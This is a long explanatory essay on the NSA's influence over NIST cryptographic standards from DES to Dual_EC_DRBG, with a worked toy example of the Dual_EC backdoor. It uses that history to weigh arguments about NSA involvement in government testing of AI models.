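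Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, wanted a public record of every comment the NSA made on a standard in preparation. He also wanted NIST and the NSA to define "consult", "coordination" and "work closely" in their written agreement. Ideally, he wrote, NIST should have no duty to coordinate with the NSA at all, which puts him partly in the other camp. He expected the NSA's advice to be useful but wanted NIST to decide when to ask for it.

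Ellen Richey, Visa's chief legal officer and chief risk officer, proposed treating the NSA as a company would treat anyone with a conflict of interest. NIST could disclose which parts of a standard came from a conflicted participant, require that participant to submit significant comments formally, have someone else review them, and keep the participant out of final decisions on its own contributions. She would have applied the same rules to companies with proprietary technology to promote. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to accuse the NSA of anything.

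Lipner also proposed that if the NSA carried out a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST could take it into account but should also publish an unclassified evaluation with consistent results. He and Richey disagreed about how to handle disputes between the agencies. Lipner wanted NIST to take them to the White House, where officials could weigh security against trade and national reputation. Richey advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's devotion to technical merit. This disagreement matters for CAISI because the White House often intervened in its affairs in 2026.

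Outside the panel, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical development of the internet's protocols, also supported open procedures. It asked NIST to improve openness in its Special Publications and recommendations as well as in FIPS (Housley 2014). Including Special Publications made sense because Dual_EC_DRBG had appeared in one.

Kostyuk and Landau make the historical argument for cooperation. They write that soon after the scandal, NIST was again a largely trusted developer of international standards and led the work on encryption that can resist quantum computers. It did this while still consulting the NSA. If foreign cryptographers could accept that arrangement after a probable backdoor, they might also accept a reformed partnership on AI testing.

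The Federation of American Scientists has the most concrete plan for AI. Mingyan Liu, who wrote it, objects to letting the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and apply it, because nobody outside the NSA would then have both the expertise and the role to catch errors. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as third-party assessors, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

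Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks this is manageable. Her assessors would be independent of the AI companies, but their independence from the government is less clear, since she recommends them partly because they already work with the agencies that run the tests. They would be well placed to catch an honest mistake, but it is harder to say whether they would contradict the NSA in a dispute.

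### Let the security agencies lead

Officials have explained this position mainly through orders and short public remarks, so part of the reasoning below is inferred. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it called "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity, and gave access only to selected organizations. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold 2026) describes the alarm that followed among governments, banks and utility companies. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. On this view, if a commercial product can do some of what an intelligence service does, the government has good reason to treat its evaluation as a matter of national security, and little time to act.

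The second reason is that testers need knowledge that governments often keep secret. To judge whether a model gives attackers something new, a tester has to know what the best attackers can already do. NSA staff know this from breaking into well-defended networks themselves. Similarly, only people cleared to know how nuclear weapons work can say whether a model's answer about them is accurate enough to be dangerous. A tester without clearance may find that a model does well on puzzles from hacking competitions but miss the one ability that matters.

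CAISI is also small. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that it lacks the staff and computing power that the big technology companies have for rigorous testing. Ji was comparing CAISI with the companies, not with the NSA, and she expected its agreements with them to help. But someone who wants good tests this year might reasonably give the job to agencies that already have the staff.

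Secrecy can also protect the public. A detailed report on what an unreleased model can do may tell attackers which model to steal or imitate and which techniques are worth trying. Publishing the results at once would also leave trusted partners less time to repair their systems. With DES, the agency's advisers could not have explained the new substitution tables without revealing the attack that the tables were meant to stop, and that attack would have worked on other ciphers.

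Finally, the security agencies need these models themselves. The national security memorandum of June 2026 directs them to form closer partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also asks them to get the most capable models to their staff quickly and to avoid depending on a single supplier, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made his August remark about "all" models while explaining that the agency had to acquire AI faster.

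General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for computer network operations, has also set up a joint task force to put commercial models on highly classified networks. The Decoder relays a Politico report, based on three unnamed sources, that the NSA's AI Security Center would supply most of the technical expertise. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force necessary because AI is becoming essential to both attack and defense. On this view, it is efficient to have the same experts test a model, secure it and learn to use it.

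Supporters of this arrangement can also point to its limits, such as voluntary participation and the clause against compulsory licensing. Kosiba said that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, but he was talking about the NSA's own use of AI, not its tests. The White House also told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The exemption makes the program less intrusive, but it is odd if the main worry is what attackers could do with a model.

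### Does NSA advice improve or corrupt civilian work?

Nearly everyone on the 2014 panel would have said that the NSA had both strengthened and weakened cryptographic standards. With DES, it helped make the cipher's tables stronger but also argued for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. Felten knew of no technical justification for the shorter key and thought it might be an early sign of the agency's "mixed motives".

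The disagreement is about whether a civilian agency can tell good advice from bad in time. Outsiders took years to understand that the changes to the tables were helpful. People who want to keep the agencies apart conclude that NIST should not rely on advice it cannot evaluate. Lipner and Felten conclude that it should learn to evaluate the advice. Supporters of an NSA lead must believe that the agency's interest in protecting American systems will usually prevail, or at least that senior officials will strike a reasonable balance.

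An adviser could give bad advice on AI tests without using a backdoor, by setting the threshold so that a useful model falls below it. There might be an honest explanation for that choice too. The AI Security Center's work for Rudd's task force worsens the conflict, because experts who formally belong to the NSA's defensive side are also helping equip people who carry out attacks.

### Do rules on paper hold?

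NIST and the NSA had written rules well before 2013, and those rules did not always protect NIST. Their 1989 agreement required a joint working group to review NIST's security techniques for consistency with national security before NIST made them public. If the two agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and possibly to the president. Nobody was to act in the meantime. Felten thought that reading this as an NSA veto might put the agreement at odds with the law. A new version in 2010 dropped the procedure, but Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in the standard for another four years.

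Critics were unimpressed by NIST's first attempt at better rules, a February 2014 draft. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, the cryptographer Tanja Lange complained that most of the document described how NIST already worked and that it stated nowhere that procedures needed to change. A later draft still allowed NIST to weigh "implications related to law enforcement and national security", and Access Now urged NIST to remove the phrase. But EPIC (2014) and its allies welcomed a NIST official's statement about explaining the NSA's part in future standards as "a great first step".

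Written rules also depend on people keeping records. Preneel could not tell from the evidence whether the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or managers over the generator, and he doubted that documents would show it if it had. Lipner warned NIST's staff not to defer to people from other agencies out of friendship or respect for rank, which depends more on habit than on procedure. He and Richey asked NIST's leaders to build a culture that would support the rules.

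The 2014 proposals are also harder to apply to CAISI because they assume that the NSA advises and NIST decides. Trump's order reverses these roles for the classified cyber tests, so a right to reject the NSA's advice would not help NIST there. A president can also change an executive order at any time, so good rules in one might not last.

### Does open review catch tampering?

Outside researchers found and publicly reported the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, but NIST kept the generator. Supporters of open review can count this as a success for the reviewers, while critics can count it as a failure of the process. Bernstein proposed reversing the default, so that NIST would delay a standard until there was clear evidence of adequate review and abandon it if the reviewers did not reach a solid consensus.

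He and Preneel also thought that NIST published far too much for outsiders to check. The competition that produced the hash function SHA-3 occupied 200 cryptographers around the world for years, according to Bernstein, and during the same period NIST issued about a dozen other cryptographic documents. Preneel wrote of "fatigue" among researchers. An agency that tests many AI models every year, each soon replaced by the next, would have a worse version of the same problem.

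There may also be weaknesses that reviewers cannot see. NIST's digital signature standard recommends a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in some encryption, and the NSA supplied the starting values that produced them. Felten explained that if the NSA secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could try about a million starting values until one produced a weak curve, and the published result would look ordinary. He knew of no evidence that the NSA had done this, and Preneel reported that most experts thought the curves were sound. But nobody could rule out such tampering by inspecting the curves, and both men wanted NIST to generate new ones in public.

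Reviewers of an AI test would need to see the questions, the scoring and the model itself. Publishing the questions can spoil the test, and only people with clearances can review classified work. Liu therefore proposes assessors inside the secret system. People who want the security agencies to lead can accept that kind of review fairly easily. Those who want separation would ask who chooses the reviewers and who is told when they object.

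### Does lost trust return?

In 2014 Preneel thought that NIST would regain trust, but slowly. Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* quotes him as saying that NIST had "lost its credibility" and would need "several years" to win back the trust of those who provide and use internet services. Felten was a little more hopeful. He wrote that cryptographers believed NIST had not wanted a backdoor or knowingly allowed one, and that they were willing to be convinced over time. Lipner noted that suspicion of the NSA's influence had lasted almost forty years, revived every so often by a new incident.

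Kostyuk and Landau's finding that NIST has largely recovered supports the optimists, but not decisively. NIST has no real rival, so some of those who kept using its standards may have had no alternative. Kostyuk and Landau also ask whether the recovery will survive changes in America's role in Europe and elsewhere and the growing fragmentation of the internet.

How much this matters depends on whom the tests are for. If the purpose is to warn the US government and a few selected companies, the testers do not need foreigners' trust, and an NSA lead does little harm. Felten argued that in cryptography even the government loses when others stop trusting NIST, because federal agencies must follow its standards and can buy ordinary commercial products only if industry follows them too. CAISI's findings do not affect the market in that way. Foreign buyers who distrust them can also turn to Britain,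 which already tests some of the same models and publishes the results.

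## How the NSA used its influence from 1973 to 1994

Between 1973 and 1994 the NSA helped shape three cryptographic standards that NIST published under its own name: the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a standard for digital signatures, and the Clipper chip. Both agencies have since released papers from those years, some heavily censored, and one of IBM's designers has explained how his team built DES. These accounts make it fairly clear that the NSA helped NIST in some ways and harmed it in others, sometimes through the same standard. The rules that Congress and the two agencies wrote in the late 1980s did little to protect NIST from the harm.

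### Why the NSA agreed to help with DES

Thomas Johnson told the story in *American Cryptology during the Cold War* (1998), a Top Secret internal history that the NSA later declassified in part. In 1968 Ruth Davis, an official at NIST, began to look into encrypting the government's computer traffic and asked the NSA for help. The plan was for NIST to ask industry for a cipher and for the NSA to judge the entries. If none was good enough, the NSA would design one.

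NIST's first call for ciphers, in 1973, drew disappointing entries. The NSA had started on its own cipher when one of its deputy directors heard about a project at IBM. IBM had begun developing a cipher called Lucifer for banks after Lloyds Bank in London asked for help protecting its cash machines, and Walter Tuchman was now modifying it for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with its own staff. IBM submitted the design after NIST repeated its call in August 1974, and the NSA helped NIST choose it as the winner.

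The NSA was divided over whether to help with the standard. Signals intelligence could suffer if a good standard spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone conversations of American officials and defense contractors on a large scale. Those who thought it more important to protect American communications than to read foreign ones won the argument.

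The NSA then discussed how to limit the damage. A single influential cipher might drive out its competitors, which would leave the agency with fewer systems to worry about. According to Johnson, the agency also considered whether a public cipher could resist everything except a massive search of all the keys and still be open to attack with "very sophisticated (and expensive) techniques". Rivest suspected something similar of Dual_EC_DRBG almost forty years later. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

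### The key length

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. Going from 64 bits to 56 cut that work by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The 48-bit key the NSA requested would have cut it by another factor of 256.

| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to find a key at the pace of the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, the NSA's request | 2⁴⁸, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 13 minutes |
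| 56 bits, the standard | 2⁵⁶, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 56 hours |
| 64 bits, the starting point | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 months |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two companies built the machine in the last column for $250,000. Kostyuk and Landau report that it recovered the key to a DES message in 56 hours. The other two times are that figure scaled by 256. Any particular search may take more or less time, depending on how early it reaches the right key.

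Critics had predicted such a machine more than twenty years earlier. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) summarizes a workshop that NIST held in August 1976. NIST officials said that a search on their existing computers would take 17,000 years, or about 134,000 keys a second. But an attacker would build special equipment. Most participants thought that building it would take two to ten years and cost $10 million to $12 million, and that it would then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. People could join this argument without secret information, because the proposal stated the key length and the rest was arithmetic and guesses about chip prices.

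Most of the scientists whom the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years. No one publicly recovered a key until 1997, when volunteers did so by linking thousands of computers online for 96 days. DES was still the federal standard then, twenty years after NIST adopted it. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a key eight bits longer gives about twelve more years of protection.

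Banks, as well as the NSA, delayed the replacement of DES. According to Johnson, the agency proposed a more sophisticated algorithm in 1987, but the banks, which had spent heavily on DES equipment, asked for no changes for the time being. Accounts also differ on how hard the NSA pushed for a shorter key in the 1970s. Kostyuk and Landau write that its pressure "forced" the shorter key, the Senate committee reported that it "convinced" IBM, and Johnson describes a compromise. IBM told the committee's staff, or at least let them conclude, that 56 bits was more than enough for commercial use. In any case, users got a weaker cipher than IBM had first planned, and the NSA had wanted it weaker still.

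### The substitution tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round, the cipher mixes half of the block with 48 bits taken from the key and passes the result through eight small substitution tables, called S-boxes. Each S-box takes in six bits and returns four. The cipher then shuffles the 32 resulting bits and combines them with the other half of the block. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. If they were linear, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key.

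NIST published the tables but not the reasons for them. At a second workshop, in September 1977, participants concluded that DES was sound but complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had brought up sensitive information, which the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss. Many people suspected that DES contained a backdoor.

The explanation began to come out about 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir published a new kind of attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how it broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. The full 16 rounds resisted the attack much better than one would expect if the designers had not known of it.

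Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

The attack uses pairs of messages. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference between them through the cipher. DES mixes in the key with the operation XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the corresponding parts of the two messages and *k* is the part of the key that DES mixes into both. The difference between the results is

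(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

and the key has dropped out. The difference then enters an S-box. Certain differences come out more often than others. In one example from Coppersmith, the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of these comes up for eight of the pairs. An attacker strings together likely steps of this kind across the rounds, obtains the encryption of an enormous number of pairs, and looks for one whose final difference matches the prediction. That pair gives away bits of the key.

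IBM's team tried to make every such path improbable. Under one of its rules, no output difference could come up for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box on the path cuts the attacker's chance to a quarter or less. The most promising path runs through three neighboring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The chance of getting past the three together is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

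Biham and Shamir found ways around the first and last few rounds, so the path has to hold for only twelve rounds. The attacker must get past the three S-boxes six times, and 234⁶ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which is close to their estimate of the number of chosen messages needed to attack the full cipher.

The attack needs about 450 times fewer chosen messages than there are possible keys. Coppersmith points out that this comparison is misleading, because an attacker can try keys on his own equipment, whereas the chosen messages have to go through a machine that holds the secret key. The messages would amount to more than a million gigabytes. If the tables had been slightly weaker, with a 1 in 64 chance of getting past them, the attack would have needed only about 70 billion messages.

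Coppersmith also explained that, after discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret so that other countries would not learn of the attack and the United States would keep its advantage over them.

How much credit the NSA deserves is less certain. Johnson writes that the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. The Senate committee found that it "indirectly assisted" in developing them. Coppersmith credits IBM's own team and mentions only that the NSA gave technical advice. He had helped design the cipher and admitted to strong opinions about it, and Johnson was writing for the NSA, so each may have favored his own employer. The safest conclusion is that the NSA knew the S-boxes were good and accepted them. DES is often used as the main example of how much a civilian agency can learn from the NSA, as Lipner used it in 2014, but IBM may have been able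 to protect the cipher from this attack without help.

The designers did not anticipate every attack. Shortly before Coppersmith's article appeared, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui devised linear cryptanalysis, a method related to differential cryptanalysis that needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith recalled that the team had used a rule that gave some protection against it, but not the stronger rule that would have worked better. He still thought that trying every key was easier than using Matsui's method. The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it may have known and kept it secret.

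### What the Senate inquiry could settle

The Senate committee investigated the suspicions about DES in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, NIST, IBM and elsewhere, wrote a classified study, and published a four-page summary the following April. The summary states that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM made all the relevant decisions.

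The committee's finding on the S-boxes has held up well, but the summary was less candid about the key. It said that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was "sufficient", which sounds like a technical judgment. It left out that the agency had asked for 48 bits and had been weighing its own ability to read traffic. Johnson writes that the NSA came out of the hearings with a "clean bill of health" but that this hardly calmed the academics.

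The academics were right about the key length in 1976, and anyone could check this by calculation. They could not settle their doubts about the S-boxes until an insider explained the design in 1994, twenty years after it was made. By then the secrecy had protected an attack technique, but it had also damaged NIST's reputation for more than a decade.

### Pressure on academic researchers

Outside review also required independent researchers who were free to study ciphers, and the NSA wanted fewer of them. Johnson writes that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work. John Pasta, who ran the foundation's mathematics and computing research, refused to let the NSA control grants. That July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute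 of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing papers on cryptography might break the export laws. Scholars consulted lawyers and wondered whether the government might arrest them.

The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative and that the NSA had not pressured the foundation. Johnson agrees about Meyer but adds that people inside the agency had already been discussing the export rules as a possible tool. His account of the foundation is harder to reconcile with the committee's. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, also got another sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, to promise to consult the NSA about future grants. Inman had his lawyers draft a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive work for up to five years, with prison for violators, but it made no progress in Congress.

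Inman had more success when he dealt with researchers openly. After a difficult meeting with the faculty at Berkeley, he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, in January 1979, and the American Council on Education agreed to act as a go-between. This led to a voluntary scheme in which a board of five, with the NSA in the minority, reviewed papers before publication. The board asked for very few changes. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the harshest critics of DES, voted for the plan, and Adi Shamir once thanked the NSA for helping to lift a secrecy order on a patent application. Johnson was not a neutral source, and some researchers still objected. The computer scientist George Davida, for one, wanted no controls at all. But the scheme is one of the few cases from this period in which the NSA accepted published limits on its role, and it caused much less resentment than the secret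 approaches.

### The 1987 Act and the 1989 memorandum

Presidents changed the division of responsibility between the NSA and the Commerce Department before Congress addressed it. Jimmy Carter made Commerce responsible for protecting sensitive information unrelated to national defense and for dealing with the private sector about it. The NSA resisted for the rest of his term. Ronald Reagan's 1984 order shifted authority toward the NSA, and a second directive from his national security adviser extended the agency's authority to computers outside the government, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

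The Computer Security Act put NIST in charge of the standards, with the NSA as adviser, and made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for issuing them. The president could reject or change a standard, but he had to do so himself, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice in the Federal Register.

In March 1989 Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, signed a memorandum on how their agencies would carry out the Act. The memorandum, reprinted in *Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996), opens by acknowledging the responsibilities the Act gave to NIST. Kammer described it in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) as "a structure for discussions" when national security and civilian concerns conflicted.

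Congress's auditors read it differently. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, went through the document for a House subcommittee six weeks after the signing. He found that it appeared to give the NSA more than the consulting role in the Act. Several things troubled him:

- The memorandum gave the NSA research programs and had NIST ask for its help on all cryptographic matters, but it set out no corresponding work for NIST. Socolar had no quarrel with the NSA's part, only with the gap on NIST's side.
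- NIST would accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without evaluating the systems itself.
- A working group of six, three from each agency, would review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them.

Socolar spent the most time on the dispute procedure, which could send a disagreement past the two secretaries and through the National Security Council to the president while work was on hold. The Act required a president who overruled NIST to tell Congress and the public, but the memorandum let him stop a standard before there was any decision to report.

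NIST replied that the group would review only proposals for new research and had no authority over finished standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay a project for a long time, and that Commerce would have to appeal to the president to restart it. He acknowledged that NIST might assert itself in practice, whatever the memorandum said, and noted that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce.

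NIST and the NSA had equal numbers on the working group, but the NSA had the advantage. A tie stopped NIST from publishing standards, which was its job, while the NSA could often get what it wanted by waiting. Kostyuk and Landau add that the Defense Department was very likely to prevail over Commerce in any appeal because of its national security mission.

### The digital signature dispute

The first large test of the memorandum was a standard for digital signatures. These let anyone check who sent an electronic document and whether somebody has altered it. The sender signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. NIST's staff wanted to use RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented and industry already used.

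RSA can also encrypt messages between people who have never agreed on a secret key, so a signature standard based on it would also have spread strong encryption. Johnson writes that the NSA had reviewed Rivest's grant application in the 1970s, but the wording was so general that the agency did not notice the threat. The NSA later used RSA in its own secure telephones.

In a January 1990 report, NIST admitted that the working group had not found a suitable public algorithm and that reconciling the competing demands looked "difficult, if not impossible". Banisar (1993) quoted the report when Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility released a set of censored papers. The papers also suggested to him that the NSA had insisted on secrecy throughout and had dominated the process. He wrote that many observers thought the agency opposed RSA because it was more secure than the alternative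 and could also encrypt. This was speculation, but it fits the agency's interests and its earlier behavior over DES.

Kammer, who was himself from NIST, overruled NIST's members of the group. Kostyuk and Landau write that he deferred to the NSA's recommendation, and they describe him as "deeply concerned about protecting national-security and law-enforcement interests". He was the son of two NSA employees. He may sincerely have thought the NSA was right, and officials in a civilian agency are entitled to care about national security. But once he agreed with the NSA, NIST's staff had nobody to take their side. A NIST leader who wanted to fight could at least have used the procedure for disputes, although the prospects would not have been promising.

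The NSA designed the algorithm that replaced RSA. According to a statement in the online newsletter PRIVACY Forum that appears to be the NSA's own, the agency preferred to have trusted central bodies manage security but modified the standard because NIST wanted a more decentralized approach. NIST approved the standard in 1994. Four years later it added RSA, which its staff had originally wanted.

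### The Clipper chip

The NSA designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, so an attacker would have 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) times as many keys to try as with DES. The government would instead get access through key escrow. Federal agencies would hold each chip's key in two parts, which they could combine when they had authority to listen.

The public learned of the plan in April 1993. When NIST proposed it as a federal standard, cryptographers, computer security experts, civil-liberties groups and members of the public objected, and only two of the 320 comments were in favor. Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST's members of the working group had also objected, and that the NSA's members overrode them. NIST approved the standard in February 1994.

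The published document did not specify the cipher, which was secret, or the method of splitting the keys. Buyers had to trust a design they could not examine, on the word of an agency that would benefit from reading their messages.

In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw anyway. Users, including criminals, could trick the system and encrypt with Skipjack, the NSA's strong cipher, without leaving the government a usable key. The Defense Department declassified Skipjack in 1998.

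In both disputes, secrecy hurt NIST as well as the public. Outsiders saw an agency that ignored its commenters and chose algorithms to suit the NSA. Few knew that NIST's own staff had argued for RSA. If NIST had published the NSA's advice along with its staff's reply, Kammer would have had to give reasons for siding with the NSA, and cryptographers would have known they had allies inside NIST.

### The 2010 memorandum

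The 1989 memorandum stayed in place for 21 years. Its 2010 replacement no longer required NIST to withhold a security technique while a dispute went up to the secretaries or the president, but it could not change NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA.

The relationship between the NSA and NIST improved well before their memorandum was replaced. Landau, in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), dates the shift to the mid-1990s, when the NSA stopped delaying the use of encryption in American communications and began to help secure them, even though its own targets could use the same systems. Snow, from the protective side of the agency, became co-chair of the working group under the old memorandum, which the auditors had seriously doubted. The flawed random-number generator also entered NIST's guidance under the old memorandum and remained there for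 more than three years under the new one. The wording seems to have made little difference in either case.

### What each view can claim

Johnson's account of the key length supports those who want to keep the agencies apart. He wrote it for the NSA's own staff, and an internal record of officials considering how to leave a public cipher open to their own attack is hard to explain away. The signature dispute also supports them, because NIST's staff made what proved to be the better choice and lost. Their case is weaker for 1973, when NIST had no cryptographer and the first entries were poor. Without the NSA, NIST would have had to rely on IBM's assurance that DES was secure. That assurance turned out to be sound, but NIST had no way to check it.

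Supporters of cooperation on the record can argue that it was never really tried, because the NSA's request for 48 bits, its objections to RSA and the design of Skipjack were all secret when NIST made its decisions. Inman's scheme for reviewing academic papers, which had published rules and an outside intermediary, worked fairly well. But openness alone would not have been enough, since NIST knew what critics thought of the key length and Clipper and went ahead anyway. It also matters who can refuse the NSA. IBM, which had its own cryptographers and a product to sell, got the NSA to accept 56 bits instead of 48. Pasta protected the National Science Foundation's grants by saying no. By 1990 NIST had capable staff who disagreed with the NSA, but its leadership did not back them.

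DES is the best example for supporters of an NSA lead. The agency helped produce a public cipher over the objections of its own interceptors, and told the Federal Reserve Board to use it for transferring funds. Those objections were reasonable, because by the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, including outside the United States. In the supporters' view, the shorter key was an acceptable compromise to get a standard that served banks well for twenty years. Clipper is much harder for them to defend. The NSA designed the cipher, kept it secret and overrode NIST's objections, so it had most of the control that supporters would give it. Almost every commenter opposed the result, and Blaze found a way to defeat its main purpose the same year NIST approved it.

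## How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

The government announced that it would hold the keys to the Clipper chip, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG could have given the NSA similar access in secret. The generator uses two published constants, and anyone who knows a certain number relating them can predict its output. A reader can work through the arithmetic by hand on a small example.

### The hidden state of a generator

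Encryption software needs random numbers for secret keys and for nonces. It uses each nonce only once and often sends it unencrypted, for example when a browser and a server open a connection. The keys and nonces usually come from the same generator, so an eavesdropper sees part of its output.

A generator keeps a secret number, called its state. When software asks for random numbers, the generator computes a new state from the old one and then computes an output from the new state. The formulas are public, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including those used as keys. Working back from an output to the state must therefore be infeasible. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the most important design goal as ensuring that nobody can predict outputs from other outputs.

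The other three generators in NIST's publication use hash functions or ciphers for these steps. Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve, which made it about a thousand times slower.

### Multiplying points on an elliptic curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, so two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 17. The point (10, 6) is on this curve because 10³ + 2 × 10 + 2 = 1022 and 6² = 36, and both leave a remainder of 2.

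Two points on the curve add up to a third. On an ordinary graph, one draws a line through the two points, finds the other place where it meets the curve, and reflects that point across the horizontal axis. The formulas for doing this also work modulo 17. Multiplying a point by a whole number *k* means adding up *k* copies of it. The multiples of *Q* = (5, 1) are:

| Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point |
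|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1*Q* | (5, 1) | 7*Q* | (0, 6) | 13*Q* | (16, 4) |
| 2*Q* | (6, 3) | 8*Q* | (13, 7) | 14*Q* | (9, 1) |
| 3*Q* | (10, 6) | 9*Q* | (7, 6) | 15*Q* | (3, 16) |
| 4*Q* | (3, 1) | 10*Q* | (7, 11) | 16*Q* | (10, 11) |
| 5*Q* | (9, 16) | 11*Q* | (13, 10) | 17*Q* | (6, 14) |
| 6*Q* | (16, 13) | 12*Q* | (0, 11) | 18*Q* | (5, 16) |

19*Q* is a special "zero" point, after which the list starts again. Counting zero, the group has 19 points, so subtracting 19 from any multiplier doesn't change the result.

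Multiplying a point is quick because you can double repeatedly. Four doublings take *Q* to 2*Q*, 4*Q*, 8*Q* and then 16*Q*. On a real curve with 256-bit numbers, a multiplication takes a few hundred such steps.

Undoing a multiplication means finding *k* from *Q* and *kQ*. On the small curve, one can look up *k* in the table. P-256, the smallest curve in NIST's standard, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, too many to store or search in a table. The best known methods take about 2¹²⁸ steps, according to NIST (2012). A machine that did a trillion steps a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Much ordinary encryption relies on this problem being hard.

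### The algorithm and its shortcut

NIST published two points, *P* and *Q*, for each curve. If *s* is the current state and x(…) stands for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator computes

*s*′ = x(*sP*), the new state, and

output = x(*s*′*Q*), without its top 16 bits.

On P-256 each output is 240 bits long, or 30 bytes. If software wants more, the generator repeats the two steps.

NIST argued that nobody could get from an output to the state without undoing a multiplication. That is true of *s*′, the state that produced the output. But an attacker who wants later outputs doesn't need *s*′. He needs the next state, x(*s*′*P*), and the output already tells him most of *s*′*Q*. Suppose that *P* = *dQ* and he knows *d*. Then

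*d*(*s*′*Q*) = *s*′(*dQ*) = *s*′*P*.

A single multiplication by *d* gives him the next state, and from then on he can run the generator himself.

### The attack on the small curve

Let *d* = 3, so that *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6), and let the starting state be 2. For simplicity, the generator drops no bits.

| Step | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(2*P*) = x(6*Q*) = 16 | x(16*Q*) = 10 |
| 2 | x(16*P*) = x(48*Q*) = x(10*Q*) = 7 | x(7*Q*) = 0 |
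| 3 | x(7*P*) = x(21*Q*) = x(2*Q*) = 6 | x(6*Q*) = 16 |

An eavesdropper sees the first output, 10, and wants the other two. Two points on the curve have 10 as their x-coordinate, (10, 6) and (10, 11), and he cannot tell which one the generator used. But three times (10, 6) is (7, 6), and three times (10, 11) is (7, 11), so either way the x-coordinate is 7, which is the generator's next state. From it he computes the second output, x(7*Q*) = 0, then the following state, 6, and then the third output, x(6*Q*) = 16.

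The shortcut reveals only later states. Knowing that the state is 7 does not help him recover earlier ones, because he would have to undo a multiplication by *P*.

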